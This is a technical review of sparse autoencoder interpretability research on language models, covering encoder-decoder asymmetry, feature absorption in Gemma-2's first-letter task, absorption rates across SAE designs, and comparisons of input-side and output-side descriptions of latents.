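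A slight correlation fits poorly with the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which one neighbour causes most of the tilt. In that case the points would lie close to the curve √(1 − *c*²), where *c* is the latent's overlap with its nearest neighbour. The encoder–decoder cosine would be 0.95 at an overlap of 0.3 and 0.6 at an overlap of 0.8. If many neighbours contribute, the nearest one matters much less, so we should expect a correlation about this weak.

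A stronger correlation would not have favored interference over absorption either. Full absorption can produce the same weights as two overlapping features, as we saw in the previous section, and the match extends to partial absorption. In the proof, the two decoder directions, scaled to length 1, overlap by

c = δ/√(1 + δ²)

so the encoder-decoder cosine of 1/√(1 + δ²) equals √(1 − *c*²), the two-feature interference formula.

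Under interference, the encoder tilts because the model's features overlap. Under absorption, the features may be perpendicular, and the sparsity penalty creates both the overlap between the decoder directions and the encoder's tilt. Plotting decoder overlap against encoder tilt therefore can't show which explanation is correct.

Firing behavior could also produce a correlation between a latent's encoder-decoder cosine and the closeness of its neighbours. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents that contributed most to total activation tended to be less interpretable and more redundant, meaning that other latents had nearly the same decoder direction. If these latents also get more or different training updates, their cosines may differ because of those updates rather than because of their close neighbours. Comparing latents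 that fire equally often and equally strongly would remove at least this possibility.

### Is the tilt just noise?

Before choosing between explanations, we should check whether the difference between the two directions is just randomness left over from training. If it is, two SAEs trained from different random seeds could agree on a latent's decoder direction, but their encoder directions would tilt away from it in unrelated ways.

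Suppose both SAEs learn the same decoder direction, and the latent's encoder-decoder cosine is *q* in each. If the two remainders are random and independent, the cosine between the two encoder directions will be about *q*², which is 0.25 for *q* = 0.5 and 0.64 for *q* = 0.8.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs that differ only in their random initialization. Each has 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because latents have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose paired them one to one across the two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using decoder directions and once using encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of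 at least 0.7 in each.

By this standard, 42% of the latents were shared. The average similarity was 0.72 where the two pairings agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed. Encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated, so there was no large group of latents with matching decoder directions but unrelated encoder directions. Random tilts would produce such a group at low values of *q*.

If the tilts were random, a shared latent would need an encoder-decoder cosine of at least about 0.84, because 0.84² is 0.7. Paulo and Belrose did not report encoder-decoder cosines, but if their latents resemble those in the table, much of the tilt must be the same in both runs. That would be evidence against noise as the cause, at least for the shared latents. It wouldn't help separate interference from absorption, since both depend on the data and the model, which were the same in both runs.

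*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) made a similar comparison between Gemma Scope latents and those of SAEs trained on text from a specific domain. Most latents with a close decoder match also had a close encoder match, while a smaller group matched one latent by encoder direction and a different one by decoder direction. These SAEs differed in training data as well as initialization, so encoder and decoder matches can agree even between SAEs trained on different data.

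*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents trained on GPT-2. Among pairs of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the decoder cosine explained 87% of the variance in how similarly the latents fired. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that this relation does not have to hold. SAE training tends to produce it, but it may be weaker for other SAEs or for pairs with lower cosines.

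*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives conditions under which encoder and decoder pairings should agree given enough training data, but points out that this agreement does not make the paired directions similar. Each latent gets the counterpart that best fits the overall pairing, even if all the candidates are poor matches. Many latents can therefore have the same counterpart in both pairings while far fewer have a close match, which is why the 0.7 threshold matters.

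End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output instead of reconstructing the activation, and their decoder directions vary a lot between seeds. In SAEs for GPT-2 Small, end-to-end latents from different seeds also overlapped much less in the inputs they fired on than latents of ordinary SAEs did. The decoder is free to write along directions that have no effect on later layers, but the variation between seeds was not limited to the decoder.

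These comparisons match encoders with encoders and decoders with decoders across runs, so they don't measure the angle between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. That angle could have any size even if both directions were the same in every run.

### Initialization, training and the choice of coordinates

In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, Oursland (2026) trained a standard SAE on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and displayed each latent's encoder weights as an image. Most looked like faint noise, with a trace of a digit in some. Oursland concluded that the structure is in the decoder and that the encoder only has to produce signals the decoder can use.

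We can't learn much about superposition from this experiment. The SAE had 64 latents for 784 pixels, so their directions could all be perpendicular, and about half of the latents were active on each image. Oursland displayed only the encoder weights, so the claim about the decoder is an interpretation. Still, the claim fits the distinction Haufe and colleagues drew between filters and patterns in brain recordings, where a filter's weights can look quite unlike the signal it extracts.

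Pixels that are zero in every image may also contribute to the difference. A latent's encoder weight for such a pixel always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on the loss and training leaves it at its random starting value. The decoder weight for the same pixel does affect the loss, because it adds brightness where there should be none, so training pushes it towards zero. The encoder image then contains noise that the decoder image lacks. This noise lowers the cosine even though the latent works perfectly and neither overlap nor the sparsity penalty is involved. Language model activations may have a milder version of the problem, in directions along which they hardly vary.

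Initialization also matters for latents that rarely fire, because they get few updates and may stay closer to their starting point. The embedding SAE started with parallel encoder and decoder directions, so its latents' average cosine fell from 1 to 0.57 during training. In an SAE initialized this way, rare latents could have high cosines because they have barely trained, while the same lack of training would leave them near zero in an SAE that starts from unrelated random vectors.

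Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the share of latents that two seeds had in common, while more latents or a larger *k* reduced it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. These results measure agreement between runs, not the encoder-decoder cosine within a run. Longer training could widen the angle between the two directions and also make that angle more reproducible. To learn how training length affects the angle, we would have to measure the cosine at successive checkpoints.

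The difference between Gemma Scope and Llama Scope is similarly hard to interpret, because the collections differ in language model, activation function and training procedure. The drop from 0.8 to 0.55 within Gemma Scope is easier to interpret, because those SAEs share a model and a general design. They also share a random seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from the team that trained them. Something about the early layers is therefore a likely cause. Early activations might contain more closely related features or more features that form hierarchies, or they might vary much more in some directions than in others.

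Uneven variation can change the cosine by itself, because the cosine depends on the coordinates. The toy SAE has encoder directions (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) and decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If we double the second coordinate of every activation, we have to halve the second entry of each encoder vector to keep the firing strengths the same, and double the second entry of each decoder vector to write the stretched activations. Every latent then fires as before and writes the same thing in the new units. The dot product of each latent's two vectors is still 1, but both cosines have risen from 0.8 to 0.94.

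Differences in cosine across layers or models therefore reflect both the SAE and the activation space it was trained on. Normalizing activations before training can also affect the cosines if it rescales some directions more than others. Comparing latents within a single SAE is safer, but the comparison can still be distorted because some latents may lie mostly in the stretched directions.

### A measurement that would separate the causes

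The cosine depends only on the length of the remainder *r*, so the direction of *r* provides additional information. If interference separates the encoder and decoder directions, *r* should point away from the decoder directions of similar latents. If absorption separates them, a parent latent's *r* should point away from its children's directions, as in the proof, where the parent's remainder is −δ*v*.

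Absorption also makes children similar to their parents, so testing only whether *r* points away from similar latents will give a positive result in both cases. Identifying which of the similar latents are children requires labeled inputs.

Suppose we have a property that we can check without the SAE, and a latent that seems to represent it. For each other latent with a similar decoder direction, we can count how many of the inputs that activate that latent have the property. It is probably a child if nearly all of them do, and a neighbour if few do. We can then fit *r* as a combination of the other latents' decoder directions, using only the parts perpendicular to *d*, and measure how much of *r*'s length the children and the neighbours each account for. The fit has to use a limited number of latents and be compared with fits using random sets of the same size, because an SAE has more latents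 than dimensions and enough of them could fit any vector.

The effect of *r* on individual inputs is a more direct check. After rescaling, and leaving out the bias, the latent's reading on an activation *x* is

e · x = d · x + r · x

so *r* · *x* is the amount by which the tilt changes the reading. If the tilt corrects interference, it should mainly remove false readings from inputs that lack the property. In the earlier example with an overlap of 0.6, it lowers the reading for feature 2 alone from 0.6 to 0. If the tilt comes from absorption, it should silence the latent on inputs that do have the property. With full absorption in the proof, it lowers the reading on *u* + *v* from 1 to 0, although the parent feature is present. A single latent may do both, and this check would show how often it does each.

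Some of these misses might come from one-step encoding rather than the penalty. Recomputing the code by exact inference with the same decoder would identify them, because if a latent fires under exact inference but not in the SAE, the encoder caused the miss.

None of the studies above includes this measurement. The test by Costa and Tolooshams comes closest, but it can't detect absorption. The measurement requires a property that has labels independent of the SAE and many obvious candidates for children. Spelling meets both conditions, because anyone can check whether a word starts with S, and every word that does is a possible child.

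## A test with a known concept: first letters of words in Gemma 2

Spelling is one of the few concepts with a correct label for every word. A language model receives most common words as single tokens, without their letters, so it can name a word's first letter only if it has learned that letter and represents it somewhere. Chanin and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B names first letters accurately for tokens of any length, although its accuracy at spelling whole words falls as the words get longer. In 2024, they used the first-letter task to look for absorption in SAEs trained on a real language model.

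### Prompts, probes and ablations

Each prompt contains a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Chanin and colleagues recorded the activation at "dog", where the model first has information about the word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the words and ran their tests on the other 20%. The S probe's success on unseen words is evidence that "starts with S" is one feature. The weights of an SAE can't provide this evidence.

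For each letter, the researchers chose the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine with the probe's weights. Comparing the probe with the encoder makes sense because both are filters in Haufe and colleagues' terms. One or two latents usually stood out. Choosing latents by how well their firing predicted the letter gave nearly the same results.

They did this for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. No SAE's latents matched the probes on F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of words activating the latent that start with the letter, and recall is the share of words starting with the letter that activate the latent. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall. In SAEs with many, they tended to have low precision and high recall.

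To test whether a latent affects the model's answer, they set its activation to zero and measured the change in

m = g(correct letter) − average g(the 25 other letters)

where *g* is the model's raw score for a letter as the next token. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back to its output, so that inserting the SAE did not itself change the answer.

### Latents 6510 and 1085

In a layer 3 SAE with 59 active latents per token, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead.

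Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other S words, so it adds a similar amount along the probe direction.

Ablating latent 1085 on "short" changed *m* by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The researchers then removed the part of latent 1085's contribution that lies along the probe and repeated the ablation. The effect almost disappeared, although that component makes up only 1.4% of the decoder direction's squared length. The model's answer therefore depended on this small S component and hardly at all on the rest of latent 1085's contribution.

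| | Latent 6510 | Latent 1085 |
|---|---|---|
| Input-side reading | Words that start with S | The word "short" |
| Where it misleads | The latent misses "short" | It leaves out the S information that the latent writes |
| Output-side reading | Writes "starts with S" | Makes the model answer S on a spelling prompt |
| Where it misleads | The model can answer S without this latent | The latent does this only for "short" |

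The inputs that activate latent 6510 most strongly do start with S, so the error in its input-side reading is easy to miss unless we look at S words that don't activate it. For latent 1085, the input-side reading correctly describes when it fires, but the output-side reading depends on the method we use. Ranking latents by the cosine between their decoder directions and the probe would place latent 1085 far below latent 6510. We see its contribution only when we multiply its decoder direction by its firing strength, or ablate it on a prompt for a word's first letter.

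Full absorption predicts the factors of five and one-fifth. Suppose the activation for "short" contains the parent direction *u* at strength 1 and a perpendicular, word-specific direction *v* at strength *s*. A single latent with a decoder direction of length 1 must fire at √(1 + *s*²) to write both, and the cosine between its decoder direction and *u* is 1/√(1 + *s*²). If the firing strength is 5, the cosine is 0.2 and *s* is about 4.9. The word-specific part is about five times as strong as the first-letter part. In the proof in an earlier section, parent and child had equal strengths.

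Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the letter the model names. They set the latent for the correct letter to zero and activated the latent for another letter at its usual strength. In the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the results ranged from complete success for some words to no effect for others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, since setting latent 6510 to zero changes nothing for a word on which it was already inactive.

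### The absorption rate

To count cases like "short" automatically, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure.

1. Find the main latents for a letter. There may be several, because SAEs sometimes split a letter into, for example, lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". A further latent counts if including it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main latents. If a letter has more than 200 misses, take a random sample of 200.
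3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on these words, using integrated gradients, a faster approximation to ablation.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. It was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer active latents per token. It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and both L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B.

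The researchers chose the thresholds by manual inspection, but judged that any value between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well as 1.0. They consider the rate an underestimate because it excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the letter together.

The ablation test also fails in late layers. From around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, attention has already copied the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Ablating a latent at the word therefore has little effect on the answer, even if that latent has absorbed the first-letter feature.

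Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations for SAEs, adapted the measure to all layers, to partial absorption and to several absorbing latents at once. Chanin and colleagues had already outlined how to do this. Instead of ablating a latent, we can calculate what share of the activation's component along the probe it writes:

share = fᵢ(dᵢ · p) / (x · p)

where *p* is the probe direction. The benchmark reports *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes include a mean absorption fraction, which counts partial absorption, and a full absorption rate, which counts only extreme cases. Both are faster to compute than the original rate, but without ablations they no longer test whether the model uses what the latent writes.

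### Absorption rates across widths and sparsity levels

The most detailed figures come from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They used nearly 169,000 tokens to test 36 SAEs from the benchmark, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They counted a token as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, no main latent fired, and another latent contributed at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe.

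The absorption rate, averaged over letters, was 22–32% in TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents and 20 to 40 active per token. It never exceeded 2.4% in TopK SAEs with at least 160 active latents per token, or 7.8% in ReLU SAEs. The table shows results for five of the SAEs. Its absorption rates are calculated over all tokens together instead of averaged over letters, so they can be higher than the averages above.

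| SAE | Active latents per token | Precision of main latent | F1 of main latent | Absorbed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4,000 latents | 40 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 4% |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 41% |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 3% |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0% |
| ReLU, 65,000 latents | 187 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 12% |

The first two rows confirm the effect of width, since both SAEs have 40 active latents. Increasing the number of active latents removes absorption but makes the main latent less specific. At 640 active latents, it fires on at least half the tokens for each of 8.9 letters on average. A latent that fires on almost everything can therefore easily have an absorption rate of zero.

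A low rate can also mean there is nothing to absorb. In ReLU SAEs with fewer than about 50 active latents, the main latents fired on only 9–70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent supplied the letter on the tokens they missed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these SAEs have no latent for the letter.

Their results also show that spelling is an imperfect ground truth. For each letter, they looked for the most specific latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. These latents usually fired on many other tokens too, especially those with the letter in second place. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". "The letter is near the start" describes such latents better than "the word starts with this letter". Many of the tokens these latents missed were non-English words whose first letter the model represented only weakly, so these misses were not absorption.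 Requiring the probe to classify a token correctly helps to exclude them.

### SAEs designed to reduce absorption

Matryoshka SAEs, which must reconstruct each input from nested groups of latents, are the best-tested design for reducing absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) first compared them with standard SAEs on synthetic features arranged in a tree. The standard SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent latents kept firing alongside their children and its decoder directions closely matched the true features.

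Absorption also occurred in a test that didn't involve spelling, using SAEs for a four-layer model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka SAEs had much lower absorption rates than the other designs and slightly worse reconstruction.

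Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs again scored best on absorption, as well as on several tests of whether latents separate different concepts, and their advantage grew with the number of latents. Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better scores on these tests, so researchers who choose a design by reconstruction alone could easily choose one with more absorption.

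But the absorption score counts only words on which a latent should fire and doesn't. Hedging, which Matryoshka SAEs make worse, adds child directions to the parent latent's encoder, so the parent is more likely to fire on those words. Some of the improvement could come from replacing absorption with hedging, which the score doesn't count. The reweighted version in *Feature Hedging*, which balances the two errors, still scored well on absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also starts from the premise that the Matryoshka design leaves some problems unsolved, and tries to make the latents more stable and less redundant.

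The first-letter task has become a standard test for new SAE designs. *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds a hierarchy into the SAE, uses it to measure both absorption and splitting. AdaptiveK SAEs, which vary the number of active latents with the complexity of the input, scored well against the benchmark's SAEs. However, the benchmark's SAEs were trained on 2,000 times as much data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from that of the training. A design that handles 26 letters well also may not handle other hierarchies. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of related concepts.

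### Can encoder-decoder asymmetry detect absorption without labels?

All these measurements require labels, which we don't have for most of the concepts we would like to find in a model. Chanin and colleagues suggest checking for encoder-decoder asymmetry, which would not require labels, although asymmetry can have other causes.

The figures for "short" suggest that the asymmetry from a single absorbed word is hard to see. In the proof, where parent and child are equally strong, full absorption lowers the encoder-decoder cosine to 0.71. If the word-specific part is *s* times as strong as the parent, the parent latent needs only a small tilt to stay silent on the word. Its encoder direction is then

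e = u − v/s

and its cosine with the decoder direction *u* is *s*/√(1 + *s*²). For *s* = 4.9, this is 0.98. The child latent has the same cosine.

A latent can therefore miss a word completely while its two directions remain almost parallel. If the words' specific directions are perpendicular to one another, it would take about 14 missed words to bring the parent's cosine down to 0.8. The layer average for Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-9B is also roughly 0.8, so a latent that missed 14 words would not look unusual. This assumes a ReLU latent without a bias. A JumpReLU latent would need even less tilt, because its reading only has to fall below the threshold.

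In TopK SAEs, absorption may not require any tilt, because competition between latents can keep the parent from firing. Zhang and colleagues examined tokens on which a specific latent fired and the main latent for the letter didn't. With 20 active latents per token, the main latent's pre-activation was still positive on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. The encoder still responded to the letter, but the latent didn't fire because its pre-activation wasn't among the 20 largest. With 80 or more active latents, the main latent's median rank on such tokens was between 500 and 2,900, so it was usually far from firing.

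Absorption can also be measured without a probe, by counting tokens that activate a specific latent for a letter but none of that letter's main latents. Across TopK SAEs, this count correlated with the probe-based rate at 0.975. The correlation rose to 0.993 when the main latents were also chosen without the probe. But the method still requires knowing each token's first letter to decide which latents belong to which letter.

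WordNet, a database that groups nouns under more general ones, can supply such labels for many concepts at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, used it to search SAEs for Pythia-160M for families such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". However, they use "absorption" for almost the opposite outcome, in which one parent direction replaces the children's separate directions. Suppose *k* children are present, each made up of the parent direction and its own perpendicular part of length *α*. Representing them separately costs λ*k* under an L0 penalty with coefficient λ. Using one parent latent costs λ + *α*²*k*, because the SAE loses the children's own parts. The parent latent is therefore cheaper when

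λ > α²k/(k − 1)

As this predicts, families with a higher estimated threshold had decoder directions that favored the parent less. In families not used to develop the measure, the correlation was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, controlling for family size. This supports the account of how SAEs represent families, but it doesn't show that general latents fail to fire on particular words, as latent 6510 fails to fire on "short".

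Hedging would produce a high encoder-decoder cosine, yet the study treats the median of 0.94 among the latents it examined at layer 6 as evidence against hedging. In TopK SAEs like the study's, a high cosine doesn't rule out absorption either.

Comparing SAEs may be a better way to find candidates without labels. Suvorikova and colleagues describe absorption as a relation between two SAEs. A general latent and a specific latent fire together in one SAE, while in the other, the general latent does not fire on those inputs and a single latent writes the sum of both contributions. We could look for this pattern without knowing what the latents represent, much as Bussmann and colleagues found that "Lily" was missing by comparing SAEs of different sizes. But the two SAEs could also differ because the narrower one merges features that the model keeps separate.

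We could also replace the probe with the suspected parent's own decoder direction. For each input on which the parent is inactive, we would calculate how much other latents write along that direction. Latent 1085 should then show a large contribution on "short", even though its encoder and decoder directions may be almost parallel. Overlapping features would also produce large contributions, so each candidate would still need a check like the one on latent 1085, to test whether removing the shared component also removes the effect on the model's answer. That check requires knowing which answer to measure.

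## Interventions and descriptions: what activates a latent compared with what it changes

Chanin and colleagues could test the "short" latent because they knew which words should activate it and which answer to measure. For most latents we know neither, so researchers use general methods to find what activates a latent and what it changes. The two results often differ. This may be because the latent's encoder and decoder directions differ, but the model's layers can also turn one kind of information into another.

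### How researchers obtain each reading

The most common input-side method is to run a large collection of text through the model and look at the passages that activate the latent most strongly. To do this for thousands of latents, researchers give the passages to a second language model, which writes a short description of each latent.

Another input-side method uses only the weights. A language model starts by looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding. If *E*ₜ is the embedding of token *t*, then

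e · Eₜ

estimates how strongly that token pushes the latent towards firing. The tokens with the highest values form the encoder-to-embedding projection.

There is a matching calculation for the output. The model's last step multiplies the final activation by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. The decoder-to-unembedding projection applies this last step directly to a decoder direction:

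N(d) · Uₜ

Here *U*ₜ is the unembedding vector for token *t*, and *N* is the normalization the model applies just before the unembedding. Researchers call this technique the logit lens.

Both projections skip layers. This is reasonable up to a point, because each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so a direction written early can persist to the end. But later layers also respond to that direction, and the projections leave out their response.

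Interventions on a latent use its decoder direction *d*. Ablation replaces the activation *x* with *x* − *f* *d*, where *f* is the latent's firing strength, and runs the rest of the model. Steering replaces *x* with *x* + *s* *d*, where the researcher chooses *s*. Steering works even on prompts where the latent would not normally fire, but a large *s* can push the model into states that no real text produces.

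| Method | Side | Parts of the latent that matter | Other layers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | Input | Encoder direction, bias, threshold | Earlier layers |
| Encoder-to-embedding projection | Input | Encoder direction | None |
| Decoder-to-unembedding projection | Output | Decoder direction | None |
| Ablation | Output | Decoder direction, firing strength | Later layers |
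| Steering | Output | Decoder direction | Later layers |

### Token projections in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng applied both projections to SAEs at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They wanted to know how many latents have a list of top tokens with one clear meaning, such as "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". A latent passes if its list meets three criteria:

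- The top ten tokens have similar spellings, measured by how many single-character edits turn one into another.
- The embeddings of these ten tokens have a high average cosine.
- The scores of the top 100 tokens have low entropy, which means that a few tokens stand out from the rest.

Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for one layer and used it for all the others. The decoder projection cutoff came from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the encoder projection cutoff came from an early layer. The table shows the share of latents that met all three criteria, averaged over layers.

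| Model | Decoder projection | Encoder projection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.0%, highest in early and late layers | 24.7%, highest in early and late layers |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.6%, highest in early and late layers | 25.2%, highest in early and late layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8%, rising from near zero to over 50% | 8.9%, high at first, negligible after the first third |

The percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. Raising them from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowers the decoder percentage for Gemma-2-9B from 50.5% to 10.0%. The pattern across layers is more stable. Over the same range of cutoffs, its rank correlation with the original pattern stays at or above 0.95 for the decoder projection and 0.72 for the encoder projection.

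Another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, judged whether the top five tokens shared a meaning. Its judgments agreed closely with the criteria, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The test included only latents that passed all three criteria or failed all three, so it left out the difficult cases in between.

The entropy criterion is also weaker for the encoder than it sounds. Its cutoffs are about 4.60, and the maximum entropy for 100 tokens is ln 100, or about 4.605, so a latent can pass even if its top 100 tokens have almost equal scores.

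Gemma's two U-shaped patterns are similar because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and its latents' encoder and decoder directions are similar. If a latent's two directions were parallel, both projections would give nearly the same token list, and the average cosine between them is about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma-2-9B.

Llama 3.1 has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and its two projections identify different latents. Many latents in early layers have a clear token list only in the encoder projection, while many in late layers have one only in the decoder projection. Liu and Deng conclude that early latents specialize in recognizing input tokens and late latents in predicting output tokens.

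The two projections use different matrices, so this split could appear even if each latent's encoder and decoder directions were the same. Suppose both directions of an early Llama latent lie exactly along the embedding of "dog". The encoder projection will list "dog" first, but the decoder projection may list unrelated tokens, because the unembedding matrix may represent "dog" along a different direction. We could separate the effect of the matrices from that of the directions by projecting each direction onto both matrices.

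### What the ablations confirm

Liu and Deng then tested whether latents with coherent decoder projections affect the tokens on their lists. They sampled up to 100 such latents at each of eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight of Llama-3.1-8B. For each latent, they took the text on which it fires most strongly, cut the text off at the token where the latent peaks, and ablated the latent there. They measured the absolute change in the logit of the latent's top token.

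Each control ablation used a latent that came from the same layer, failed all three criteria, had a decoder vector of nearly the same length, and fired at the same position. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the coherent latents, depending on the layer, and at most 0.13 for the controls. The coherent latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs.

So the decoder projection does predict something about the model's output, but two of Liu and Deng's choices favor the coherent latent and may inflate the difference. First, they measured the logit of a token that had no particular connection to the control. Second, they matched the lengths of the decoder vectors but not the firing strengths, and they ran each pair on text where the coherent latent fires most strongly, so it probably wrote a larger vector than the control. Ablating the coherent latent also changed the full next-token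 distribution far more than ablating the control did. The larger vector could explain that result, but the choice of token cannot.

Liu and Deng also point out that ablation tests only what a latent writes to the activation. Ablation removes *f* *d* from the activation, and the encoder's only role is to set *f*. If we predict from the encoder projection that "dog" activates a latent, ablating the latent cannot confirm or refute the prediction. To test it, we have to change the input and see whether the latent fires.

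A latent can also have effects that no token list describes. An attention head computes a query and a key at each position, and the dot products between a position's query and the keys of the positions it can attend to determine how much information the head takes from each. Liu and Deng multiplied the decoder directions by the query and key matrices of the next layer. They then simulated how each latent, acting as a query, would divide a head's attention among all the SAE's latents.

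They call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten latents receive more than 95% of this attention. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of latents meet this definition, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating a query specialist typically changed the head's attention at that position at least 43 times as much as ablating a matched control. A smaller group of latents, the key hubs, receive attention from many queries. Ablating a key hub changed the attention to its position 9 to 37 times as much as ablating the control.

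In most layers of the Gemma models, latents with coherent token lists took part in attention less than other latents, but in Llama's early layers they could take part more. A latent with an unreadable decoder projection may therefore have a specific function in the next layer, which someone who looked only at its effect on tokens would miss.

### Comparing descriptions of inputs with descriptions of effects

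In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini describe latents from three kinds of evidence and compared the descriptions. The first kind was the latent's top-activating texts, and the second was the projection of its decoder direction onto the unembedding. For the third, they amplified the latent on 32 random passages and recorded which tokens' logits changed most.

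They sampled 40 latents per layer from each of several SAEs, for a total of 4,160 in Gemma-2-2B, 2,560 in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,880 in GPT-2 Small. They also examined 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct. Every description had to pass two tests.

In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the latent more strongly on average than the other five.

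In the output test, the researchers steered the model with the latent and, separately, with two random latents. They then asked another language model to pick which of the three sets of generated texts matched the latent's description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the steering strength so that each latent changed the model's next-token distribution by a similar amount.

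Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, and those based on output evidence did better on the output test. The differences reached 15 to 30 percentage points. For SAE latents, descriptions that combined all three kinds of evidence did better on both tests than those from any one method alone. In Gemma-2-2B, the improvement over the best single method was 6 to 10 points.

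The researchers also read 100 pairs of descriptions for Gemma-2-2B latents, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. In each pair, one description came from activating texts and the other from the decoder projection.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| The output description is a more general version | 23% |
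| No clear relation | 13% |

For example, one latent fires on text about competition in business and finance, and steering with it makes the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Both descriptions are correct, but we would not have guessed either one from the other. These shares may not apply to latents whose descriptions fail one of the tests.

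Output evidence can also correct mistakes on the input side. Some latents appear dead because they never fire on the texts researchers have tried. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts for 1,850 such latents in Gemma-2-2B, using tokens and descriptions from the two output methods. They activated 62% of the apparently dead latents in SAEs on the residual stream and 9% of those in SAEs on MLP layers. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was only the beginning-of-text marker followed by one of the suggested tokens. These latents had seemed dead because the original texts didn't contain the right tokens.

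Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their output test as fairly noisy. Their output methods also can't describe properties that no word expresses, such as a token's position, and they did not distinguish tokens a latent promotes from those it suppresses. More importantly for this report, the study compares firing patterns with effects and does not report whether latents with conflicting descriptions have a larger angle between their encoder and decoder directions.

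### Latents that work for steering

People who want to steer a model towards a topic often choose a latent that fires on texts about that topic. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, showed why this often fails. They sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and gave each latent two scores, both based on the top 20 tokens of its decoder-to-unembedding projection.

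The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. It doesn't use the encoder direction itself, only the firing pattern. For the output score, they steered strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and found the listed token with the best rank. If that token has rank *r* and probability *p*, and the vocabulary contains |*V*| tokens, its weighted probability is

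P = (1 − r/|V|) p

The output score is the increase in *P* that steering causes.

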